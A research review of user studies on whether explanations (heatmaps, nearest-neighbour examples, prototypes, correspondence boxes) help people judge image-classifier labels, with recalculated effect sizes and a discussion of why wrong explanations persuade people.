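In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) included a group that worked without the AI. Their studies had 1,626 participants and covered three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, which left room for each to correct the other. On the review tasks, participants earned a bonus if they beat the AI's accuracy by a clear margin.

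Every combination of people and AI was more accurate than either alone. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation did not significantly change accuracy. People scored 88% when the words behind the AI's answer were highlighted, and highlights chosen by a person instead of an algorithm did no better. In general, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, though on book reviews one type of explanation helped even when the AI was wrong.

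In this study, Bansal and colleagues found complementary performance both with and without explanations, but no extra benefit from explaining. Nguyen and colleagues mistakenly cite it as one that did not find complementary performance with explanations. The ImageNet results look similar, since the team gains there came from splitting the work by confidence, and the best team had no explanation.

Bansal and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy. In nearly all of them, the AI alone would have been more accurate than people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 51% for people alone, about 75% for people with the AI, and 87% for the AI alone. The AI helped people, but these results give a designer who cares only about accuracy no reason to keep people involved.

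*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a later review, found the same pattern on a larger scale. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which had to report the accuracy or quality of the work done by people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 2022 correspondence study could not have met this requirement. The review expresses differences in units of standard deviation, using a statistic called Hedges' *g*.

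| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with an AI than without one, but the human-AI team did worse than the better of the two alone. Showing explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

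The exception was when people alone were more accurate than the AI. In one experiment on classifying bird images, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 55% alone and 69% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits the 2022 study, where users helped with everyday objects but not with birds that are hard to tell apart.

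The review has less evidence about dividing the work between people and the AI in advance, as a confidence threshold does. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and the AI beforehand. Their average result was positive but very uncertain (+0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87).

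Explanations may also work better when people can learn from them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same papers and found that only 10 of the 74 had any condition in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. When people saw explanations without this feedback, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.31). With feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer and still found no benefit from explanations.

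Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions under which a human-AI team beats both the person and the AI alone. These conditions depend on each being able to spot and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found that a much stronger AI can prevent this because people stop correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap". Teams could still succeed when people were biased towards the AI's advice, provided that the person and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

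*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proposes that teaming a human with an AI stops helping in image classification once the correlation between their errors exceeds a limit. With *K* equally common classes, the limit is roughly the two-class limit divided by √(*K* − 1). This gives 0.75 for two classes and 0.19 for 16, and the observed limit on a 16-class version of ImageNet was 0.20, across 4,000 human-AI pairs. The rule suggests that with more classes, human and AI errors must be less correlated for teaming to help. Extending the rule to 200 bird species would be risky, especially since users in an accept-or-reject task have only two possible answers.

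## How do heatmaps, plain examples and prototypes compare?

The 2022 correspondence study compared boxes with plain examples and with no explanation, but not with heatmaps or prototypes. The main evidence on heatmaps comes from the 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues. For each dataset, all participants judged labels from the same classifier on photos from the same pool. Seeing three similar training photos made people more accurate with everyday objects but less accurate with dog breeds. Neither of the two standard heatmap methods helped people catch more errors in ordinary photos.

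### Five displays and one pool of photos

The AI was ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50 that labelled 73.31% of ImageNet photos correctly. The team recruited 320 lay users, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs, and gave each of them one display throughout. Every user saw the photo, the label and the confidence score. The displays differed in what they added:

- **No explanation:** nothing further.
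- **GradCAM:** a GradCAM heatmap, as described earlier.
- **Extremal Perturbation:** a heatmap from a method that searches for the small share of pixels that makes the classifier most confident in its label.
- **Salient-object map:** a heatmap from a separate network that marks the most prominent object in the photo and ignores the classifier.
- **Three examples:** the three training photos from the predicted class that most resemble the input.

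The salient-object map is a control because it contains no information about the classifier. If GradCAM helps because it shows what the classifier used, people should do better with it than with the salient-object map. The practice screens described all three heatmaps as showing the regions behind the AI's guess, which was false for the salient-object map.

For each dataset, the team picked 150 photos that the AI labelled correctly, 150 that it mislabelled and 150 adversarial photos. An adversarial photo has small pixel changes that a person may barely notice but that are calculated to make the classifier choose a wrong label. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so a user who always said "no" would have scored about 67%. The table gives average accuracy on each dataset, followed by the standard deviation (SD) among users.

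| Display | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Dogs accuracy (%) | ImageNet SD | Dogs SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.44 | 61.71 | 8.25 | 11.39 |
| GradCAM | 72.58 | 60.56 | 8.11 | 9.27 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 | 6.88 | 10.57 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 | 7.63 | 10.87 |
| Three examples | 76.08 | 57.20 | 5.86 | 10.58 |

On ImageNet, users shown examples scored 3.6 points higher than users shown no explanation, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.0 to 7.3 (own calculation). Nguyen and colleagues report that examples significantly beat GradCAM and the salient-object map, but they don't report a significant lead over no explanation. The three heatmaps didn't differ significantly, so GradCAM's half-point lead over the salient-object map isn't evidence that people benefited from seeing what the classifier had used.

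On dog images, accuracy fell by 4.5 points with examples and by 5.0 with Extremal Perturbation. The team reports both drops as significant on a rank-based test, though a simple interval for the effect of examples runs from −9.9 to +0.9 points (own arithmetic). All five groups did worse than someone would have done by rejecting every label.

The ImageNet result conflicts with the 2022 study, in which users shown plain examples did worse than users given no explanation. However, those two groups judged labels from different classifiers.

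### Catching errors and accepting right labels

Overall accuracy combines users' judgments of right and wrong labels, so it doesn't show how a display affected each. The next table covers only the ordinary photos, half of which had wrong labels. It shows the share of wrong labels that users rejected (the correct rejection rate) and the share of right labels that they rejected (the false rejection rate).

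| Display | ImageNet, wrong labels (%) | ImageNet, right labels (%) | Dogs, wrong labels (%) | Dogs, right labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.8 | 14.4 | 41.7 | 24.9 |
| GradCAM | 59.4 | 10.9 | 39.5 | 22.2 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 60.3 | 13.3 | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Salient-object map | 60.4 | 16.2 | 46.2 | 28.8 |
| Three examples | 63.3 | 10.7 | 33.0 | 20.4 |

On ImageNet, users shown examples judged both correct and wrong labels more accurately than users given no explanation. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.58, compared with 1.34, but the interval for this difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, even assuming every judgement was independent (own arithmetic).

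On dogs, the examples made people more likely to accept both wrong and right labels. They rejected 8.7 fewer of every 100 wrong labels and 4.4 fewer of every 100 right ones, while d′ barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.39 (own arithmetic). Boxes had the opposite effect on bird labels in 2022. The salient-object map made people more likely to reject both wrong and right dog labels. People caught the most errors on dogs with this map, even though it gave them no useful information about the breed. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the extra rejections to the map's poor quality. It often covered the dog's whole body or even irrelevant areas, and users apparently took that as a reason to doubt the AI.

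When the AI mislabelled an everyday object with a confidence score below 30%, users who saw examples rejected the label 88.6% of the time, compared with 78.6% for users with no explanation. When the AI was wrong with a score of 80% or more, the rates were 44.8% and 43.2%. Examples therefore helped most with errors that a confidence threshold could have flagged anyway. On dog photos, examples made users less likely to reject wrong labels at every confidence level.

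For scores between 40% and 60%, examples slightly reduced the share of ImageNet errors that users caught, from 59.2% to 55.0%. However, Nguyen and colleagues judged that about 63% of the photos that users with examples got wrong in this range had debatable labels, such as a photo of a prominent spider labeled "spider web".

Examples can expose an error only if the user can see the difference between the correct class and the one the AI chose, which may be why they help more with everyday objects. When the AI labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the three examples showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photo lacked. GradCAM highlighted the bird, as it would have done for a correct label. But when the AI mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute, the examples showed malamutes that looked nearly the same as the dog in the photo.

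Adversarial photos produced a similar split. The AI mislabeled every photo, so accuracy here equals the correct rejection rate. On ImageNet, users with examples caught 75.07% of the errors, about four points more than users with no explanation. On dogs, users with no explanation caught the most, roughly 68% compared with 58% for users with examples (my calculation from the published averages).

### Does knowing the subject or the method help?

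Before each question, users said whether they knew the class. Users shown examples scored 76.46% on ImageNet classes they said they knew and 74.32% on the others. On dogs, they scored slightly lower on breeds they said they knew (56.35%) than on the rest (57.75%). A person can know what a malamute is without being able to tell it from an Eskimo dog, so self-reported familiarity seems a poor guide to whether examples will help.

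The study also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning on ImageNet. They were experts on classifiers but not on the things in the photos. The six who saw examples averaged 76.67% and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.00%. Nguyen and colleagues call examples significantly more useful to experts, but an interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 19 points (own arithmetic). Experts scored about the same as lay users when shown examples and lower than lay users when shown GradCAM. In this small sample, understanding how a heatmap works did not appear to make it more useful.

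### What happens at the natural mix of photos?

The test contained far more errors, and stranger confidence scores, than ordinary use would. To estimate accuracy on ordinary photos, Nguyen and colleagues applied the weighting described earlier to six bins of 50 photos, sorted by the AI's correctness and confidence:

estimated accuracy = Σ (share of photos in the bin) × (users' accuracy in the bin)

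The table shows this calculation for dogs, with the shares from the study's appendix.

| AI's label and confidence | Share of photos (%) | No explanation (%) | Three examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 80% or more | 70.93 | 86.67 | 97.46 |
| Right, 40% to 60% | 10.45 | 74.07 | 76.92 |
| Right, below 30% | 1.12 | 64.41 | 60.42 |
| Wrong, below 30% | 3.20 | 66.96 | 56.00 |
| Wrong, 40% to 60% | 9.74 | 32.77 | 24.55 |
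| Wrong, 80% or more | 4.56 | 25.86 | 18.75 |
| Weighted average | 100 | 76.45 | 82.88 |

Examples lowered accuracy on dogs in the test but raise it by 6.4 points at these weights. The gain comes from the first row, the right labels with high scores. These make up 71% of all labels, and users with examples accepted nearly all of them. Overall, users with examples would reject 29% of wrong labels and 6% of right ones, compared with 37% and 15% for users with no explanation (own arithmetic). So whether examples hurt on dogs depends on whether the designer wants more right answers overall or more errors caught.

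The 6.4-point gain is uncertain by about five points either way, because the first row comes from just over 100 judgements per display (own arithmetic). The estimate also depends on the earlier assumption that people behave the same way when errors are rarer.

The weighted results for all five displays appear below. The published figures match these calculations to within 0.02 points where the paper states them.

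| | ImageNet (%) | Stanford Dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84.8 | 76.5 |
| GradCAM | 88.8 | 79.8 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 88.0 | 76.0 |
| Salient-object map | 86.9 | 75.0 |
| Three examples | 88.2 | 82.9 |
| AI alone, as published | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| AI alone, same photos as users (own arithmetic) | 84.5 | 83.9 |

As in the 2022 study, "AI alone" means accepting or rejecting each label based on a confidence threshold. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people with any of these displays beat AI alone on ImageNet, but that only people shown examples beat it on dog images.

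But the published comparison uses different photos for the AI and for people. The photos shown to people came from six bins, which leave out scores from 30% to 40% and from 60% to 80%. The AI's published figures include these photos, which make up about a fifth of each dataset. Many of them are hard to judge correctly with a score threshold. On the photos in the bins, an AI that accepts its labels at scores of 60% or more is right 84.5% of the time on ImageNet and 83.9% on dogs.

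On this fairer comparison, ImageNet users with no explanation match the AI, while users with GradCAM or examples still beat it by about four points. On dogs, users don't beat the AI with any display. A user who accepted every dog label would score 82.5%, almost the same as users with examples (own arithmetic).

GradCAM's four-point advantage over no explanation on ImageNet also has little to do with catching errors. Almost all of it comes from correct labels with high confidence scores, of which GradCAM users accepted 98% and users with no explanation accepted 92%. The two groups rejected nearly the same share of wrong labels at every confidence level.

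### Can an automatic score replace a user study?

User studies are slow, so developers often judge heatmaps by automatic scores. Nguyen and colleagues tested three of these, all of which compare the heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object:

- The **Pointing Game** counts a heatmap as correct if its most intense point falls inside the box.
- **Intersection over Union** divides the area shared by the heatmap and the box by the total area that they cover.
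- **Weakly supervised localisation** draws a new box around the heatmap's highlighted area and counts it as correct if its Intersection over Union with the human box is above 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether people were more accurate on photos whose heatmaps scored well. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the scores had weak correlations with accuracy, at 0.21 for the Pointing Game, 0.22 for Intersection over Union and 0.15 for localisation. A correlation of 0.22 explains about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, the correlations were −0.06 for the Pointing Game and −0.02 for Intersection over Union. On dog photos, the correlations for both methods were between −0.12 and 0.07.

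This test has two limitations. Only about two people judged each photo with each display, so the accuracy for a single photo is very noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The test also covers only correctly labelled photos, because a box that a person drew around a beagle can't show where a heatmap for "Walker hound" should point, so it provides no direct evidence about wrong labels. A simpler reason to doubt these scores is that a heatmap gets full marks for covering the object, even though this doesn't tell the user whether the label is right.

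### Heatmaps and prototypes without class names

In the 2021 study, users could see the AI's label and could often judge it from what they already knew. Kim and colleagues designed *HIVE* to isolate the effect of the explanation. They used bird species and hid the names of the predicted classes, so participants could rely only on the explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each and tested two heatmap methods and two prototype methods.

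The heatmap methods were GradCAM and BagNet. BagNet is a classifier that adds up the evidence for each class from small regions of the photo, so its heatmap shows exactly how much each region added to the total. The prototype methods were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the photo contains that step's prototype.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they believed the prediction.

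| Explanation | Right predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The last column is the better measure of usefulness, because someone who believes every prediction also believes all the right ones. ProtoPNet and BagNet did best on birds, but participants varied so much that each difference for birds is uncertain by about 9 to 13 points either way (my calculation). BagNet did much worse on ImageNet than on birds, so these figures don't support a general ranking of heatmaps and prototypes.

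Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias. All participants saw explanations, because the class names were hidden and they would otherwise have had nothing to judge. The study therefore shows that people tended to believe wrong predictions, but not how much the explanations contributed.

In the four-way distinction task, random guessing would score 25%. When the AI's top prediction for a bird was right, participants identified it 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the AI was wrong, the score fell to 26.4% for GradCAM and 32.0% for BagNet. The study didn't test the prototype methods on wrong predictions.

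Participants also guessed which of the four classes the AI had chosen. With GradCAM, they guessed correctly 69.2% of the time when the AI was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. The heatmaps gave people some idea of which class the AI had chosen but almost no idea whether that choice was correct, which explains both GradCAM's high score and its collapse.

The prototype methods had to be simplified before lay people could use them. ProtoTree can take up to ten steps to reach a decision, but participants judged only the last two. A likely reason for the poor results is that people's judgments of what looks alike differ from the models' scores. Participants' ratings of how well each prototype matched the photo had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. Confusion about decision trees wasn't the cause, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple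 tree correctly.

Participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. A designer who asks users which display they prefer may therefore choose one that doesn't help users find errors.

### Objections to *HIVE*, and a larger study of prototypes

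Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several of *HIVE*'s choices. *HIVE* asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people interpret differently. It assumed that every prototype makes sense by itself, although some point to bare background. It grouped prototypes by class and hid their activation values, which isn't how the models use them. It also marked prototypes with rectangles, which can cover part of the bird even when the model is responding to the background beside it.

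These objections apply most to the similarity ratings and to using *HIVE*'s scores to judge the models themselves. They apply less to the finding that people believed wrong predictions, because a product would also have to simplify its prototypes for display, and its users would also have to decide whether to believe the result. Davoodi and colleagues also object that *HIVE* judged explanations by the true class, although participants didn't know the species, but that is the right test of whether explanations help people catch errors.

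Davoodi and colleagues then ran their own study on birds, cars and a small set of cats and dogs. They tested six prototype classifiers and ACE, a method that extracts visual concepts but does not classify images. They outlined the exact area of strong activation instead of drawing rectangles, and replaced ratings with choices between pairs, with "both" and "none" as options. The table gives the share of prototypes that people found understandable, the share of matches they found similar, and how often they could work out the AI's decision from its ten strongest prototypes.

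| Method | Prototype understandable (%) | Match looks similar (%) | AI's decision guessed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | not applicable |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

The middle column supports *HIVE*, even though the method was different. Even for TesNet, people thought fewer than half of the matched regions resembled the prototype. Davoodi and colleagues explain that these models classify a photo correctly as long as it is closer to the right class's prototypes than to any other's. A match can therefore help separate two species even if it looks wrong to a person.

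The results in the last column are much better than *HIVE*'s, but they come from an easier task. Each prototype came with a class number and a relative confidence, so participants could largely answer by adding up the confidences for each class. The team also kept only photos for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Ten are enough for just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, because each decision depends on many prototypes that several classes share.

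None of the three measures shows whether people can reject a wrong label. Someone who correctly guesses that the AI chose "Indigo Bunting" may not know whether the bird is one. Both studies suggest that prototypes can make a model's decision easy to follow, but neither compared people's judgments of named labels with and without prototypes.

### Marked regions against a typical example in chest X-rays

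A randomised trial in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation among users who know the subject. In the trial, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supported the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a good AI.

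| | Marked regions | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct when the AI was right (%) | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Diagnosis correct when the AI was wrong (%) | 23.6 | 26.1 |
| Time on the advice when the AI was right (seconds) | 19.0 | 22.7 |

Marked regions helped physicians follow good advice and follow it faster. When the advice was wrong, the 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −11 to +6 points for marked regions (own arithmetic). To count as correct in the second row, a physician had to reject the AI's diagnosis and also find the right one, so the row isn't a correct rejection rate. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the trial can't show whether either display was better than advice alone.

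On ImageNet, by contrast, examples did at least as well as heatmaps. One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist already knows what pneumonia looks like and gains more from being shown where to look, whereas a lay person may not know what a lorikeet looks like. The displays also differed in quality, since the physicians saw expert-drawn regions and a single typical case, while the ImageNet users saw an algorithm's heatmap or three photos chosen to resemble the input.

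### Where correspondences fit

No study has tested correspondences against heatmaps with the same users and photos, so any ranking must combine separate experiments. The table shows how each display changed the share of labels that users rejected, in percentage points. The first four rows, from the 2021 study, compare each display with showing no explanation. The last row, from the 2022 study, compares CHM-Corr's boxes with the same examples without boxes. All the figures are this report's own calculations from the published rates. Prototypes are missing because neither study of them had a comparable baseline.

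| Display | Everyday objects, wrong labels | Everyday objects, right labels | Similar breeds or species, wrong labels | Similar breeds or species, right labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | −1.4 | −3.5 | −2.2 | −2.7 |
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.5 | −1.1 | −9.2 | −3.9 |
| Salient-object map | −0.4 | +1.9 | +4.5 | +4.0 |
| Three examples | +2.5 | −3.7 | −8.7 | −4.4 |
| Boxes added to examples | +1.2 | about +1.5 | +14.7 | +6.7 |

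For animals that are hard to tell apart, people rejected 6.5 fewer of every 100 wrong labels with plain examples than with GradCAM, and 14.7 more with boxes added to the examples than with plain examples. The first result comes from dogs and the second from birds, and the tests also differed in their classifiers, methods of choosing examples and shares of wrong labels. If both effects carried over to one task, people would reject about eight more of every 100 wrong labels with boxes than with GradCAM, but also about five more of every 100 right ones. It is plausible that boxes would have these effects, but their size is little more than a guess.

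## Why do explanations of wrong predictions persuade people?

In the 2021 study, people who saw three example photos accepted more wrong dog-breed labels than people who saw no explanation. Results like this have three common explanations: the display may offer evidence for only one answer, people may treat any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, or checking may take more effort than it seems to be worth. All three could be true at once, but they imply that different displays will mislead people. For image labels, the evidence fits the first and third better than the second.

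### Three accounts of over-reliance

A nearest-neighbour (kNN) display shows only photos of the species the AI named. If the AI mistakes a California Gull for a Western Gull, the user sees the Western Gulls that look most like the bird in the photo and no California Gulls. In the appendix of the 2022 correspondence study, Nguyen and colleagues report that users shown plain kNN examples accepted this mistake 21 times. Those users accepted their five most commonly missed mistakes 67 times, while users without an explanation accepted theirs 49 times (totals calculated for this report). The two groups judged different errors, so this is only a hint that lookalike photos make wrong labels more convincing.

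The second account is that people trust an AI more because it gives an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) trace both this idea and the related idea that explanations anchor people to the AI's answer to earlier research. They propose the third account themselves, which is that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits and rely on the AI when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

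The table shows what each account predicts for a user facing a wrong label.

| Change to the task | One-sided evidence | Sign of competence | Effort of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show examples that match the photo less well | Fewer people accept the label | No change | Fewer accept it, if the mismatch is easy to see |
| Show an irrelevant explanation instead of none | No change | More people accept it | No change, since it makes checking no easier |
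| Pay more for correct answers | No change | No change | Fewer people accept it |

The 2021 study came close to testing the second row. Its salient-object map contained no information about the classifier, yet it didn't noticeably reduce the share of wrong labels people rejected. Adding boxes to example photos gave people more explanation, yet it made them more likely to reject bird labels. We wouldn't expect either result if any explanation made people more trusting.

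### When do people bother to check?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one reading-comprehension task, for example, reading the AI's explanation was about as much work as reading the passage. People then have little reason to use the explanation, and many accept the AI's answer.

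To test this account, the team ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation, because checking it was much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand and higher pay for correct answers both reduced over-reliance further. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder tasks.

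A simple formula captures the main idea, although it isn't the paper's own. Checking is worthwhile if

*e* × *q* × *v* > *k*

Here, *e* is how often the user expects the AI to be wrong, *q* is the chance that checking exposes a wrong answer, *v* is the value of catching one, and *k* is the time and effort checking takes. The formula leaves out right answers that the user might reject after a careless check.

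Suppose a user expects 15% of labels to be wrong and earns 10 cents for each error caught. If checking exposes 80% of errors, the user earns an average of 0.15 × 0.80 × 10 = 1.2 cents per label. If it exposes only 10%, as it might for two nearly identical gulls, the average is 0.15 cents. A few seconds of checking may be worth 1.2 cents to the user but not 0.15 cents. Even a conscientious person could therefore reasonably stop checking bird labels, because looking harder rarely helps.

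The maze results are good evidence that effort and reward affect over-reliance, but they are weaker evidence about bird photos. Anyone can trace a route through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. Explanations are more valuable for harder mazes because they remain easy to check. When a bird is hard to identify, the explanation is often hard to check too.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found direct evidence that people skip explanations. Their analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. In the second of two rounds, the team hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option in one explanation. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

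People may not have ignored every explanation, though, because they seem to have checked them mainly when the AI disagreed with their first answer. Across all the cases, they spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed.

The same habit could lead to mistakes with bird photos. If a gull looks like a Western Gull at first glance and the AI calls it a Western Gull, the user has no disagreement to resolve and may barely look at the boxes. This may be one reason the boxes didn't help with the mix-ups that people missed most often in the 2022 study, although that study didn't record first impressions.

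When the AI disagreed with their first answer, Spillner and colleagues' participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The explanation was a table with the important data highlighted, a bar chart or a text, and the format also mattered. People without AI experience who read the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. They also took longer to decide than people with no explanation, but the extra time did not make them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

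This result gives some support to the second account, because the text persuaded people almost regardless of whether the AI was right. However, the groups with highlighting or no explanation took part in the first round, while the text and bar-chart groups took part in the second, which used a different AI. The change of AI could explain part of the difference, and the team treats the whole analysis as exploratory.

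### What can a user verify from a pair of matching patches?

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help people make better decisions only when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A route through a maze allows this. Two boxed patches allow it only partly, because the user can see whether the patches look alike but not whether the resemblance means the birds are the same species.

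A match supports the label only if it would be less likely with a wrong label. Suppose a user thinks a label is equally likely to be right or wrong. Let *a* be the chance of seeing a good match if the label is right, and *b* the chance of seeing one if it is wrong. After seeing the match, the user should believe the label with probability

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The following numbers are invented. If the AI has confused two blue species, a good match between blue feathers might appear 95% of the time when the label is right and 90% when it is wrong. The match should raise the user's belief that the label is right from 50% to only 51%. If the species have different beaks, a good match between beaks might appear 90% of the time when the label is right and 20% when it is wrong. That match should raise the user's belief from 50% to 82%.

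A user who doesn't know which feature separates the species can't tell these two cases apart, because both screens show a convincing pair of patches. CHM-Corr displays only the most similar pairs, so good matches are common whether the label is right or wrong.

In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification app noticed part of this problem. They commented on several kinds of explanation, including prototypes with boxes around parts of the user's photo. They found the boxes helpful for verifying the AI's answer, but complained that some prototypes were ambiguous or uninteresting, and suggested asking bird experts and app users to help select the features. One participant remarked that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet". Someone without that participant's knowledge of birds might count a well-matched foot as good evidence.

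Showing people where to look can help if the regions are well chosen. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), people saw a photo of a bird and tried to find the same kind of bird in a gallery. Those who failed tried again after seeing the regions an AI had ranked as most important. The paper reports that these regions helped people correct their mistakes. However, they were comparing several candidate photos, whereas a correspondence display shows photos of only one species.

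A novice also needs to know how much members of one species vary. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) studied this problem with written characters. When people saw example-based explanations for characters in Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know, they tended to quickly judge the AI's mistakes as correct. The paper suggests that experts know how odd a familiar character can look before it becomes a different one, and that examples may help non-experts with variation within a class but not with differences between classes.

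If this holds for birds, examples should make people better at accepting the right label for an unusual-looking bird, but not at rejecting a wrong label for a bird that resembles the labeled species. Plain examples had roughly this effect in the 2022 study, where kNN users rejected very few labels, whether right or wrong. Boxes let people compare parts more closely, but they still don't show how much a bird can differ before it belongs to another species. Photos of other candidate species could supply some of that information.

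### When the explanation doesn't match the label

If an explanation persuades people through its content, changing the content should change their answers even when the AI's label stays the same. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested this on bird photos with 136 participants in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. They used a six-bird identification test to sort participants into experts and non-experts, because people's own ratings of their skill can be unreliable. They then randomly assigned each person to receive explanations as either a sentence describing the bird's markings or three similar photos without species names.

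Each participant judged 12 birds. They identified the bird on their own, clicked to reveal the AI's label and explanation, and answered again. The 12 birds covered four combinations, with three birds in each:

| AI's label | Explanation | What the three photos show |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | The bird's true species |
| Right | "Incorrect" | At least two birds of other species |
| Wrong | "Correct" | The wrong species that the AI named |
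| Wrong | "Incorrect" | At least two birds of species other than the one named |

An explanation counts as "correct" here if it fits the AI's label, even if the label is wrong. In one case, the AI labelled a Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three examples were Tennessee Warblers, so the explanation counts as incorrect even though it shows the right species. In the third row, everything on the screen supports the same wrong answer, as it does for users shown plain nearest-neighbour examples in the 2022 study.

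The team judged the text explanations by the same rule. They compared each sentence with an online field guide's description of the species the AI chose, and counted the sentence as incorrect if any part didn't fit. For example, a sentence describing a Cerulean Warbler's grey head was incorrect because the species doesn't have one. An expert can spot this mistake from memory, but a non-expert can only check whether the bird in the photo has a grey head, not whether a Cerulean Warbler should. A non-expert would have the same problem with a vision-language model that names a bird and lists its markings.

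The three accounts lead to different predictions for this experiment. If explanations persuade people only by being present, correct and incorrect ones should have the same effect. If their content matters, people should be more likely to keep a right label when the explanation is correct, and more likely to accept a wrong label when the examples are consistent with it. Under the effort account, experts should also notice mismatches more often, because checking is easier for them.

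According to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), incorrect explanations reduced people's classification accuracy, especially among non-experts. This suggests that people respond to what an explanation contains and not just to its presence, and that non-experts depend more on the content, as we'd expect if they know less about the subject.

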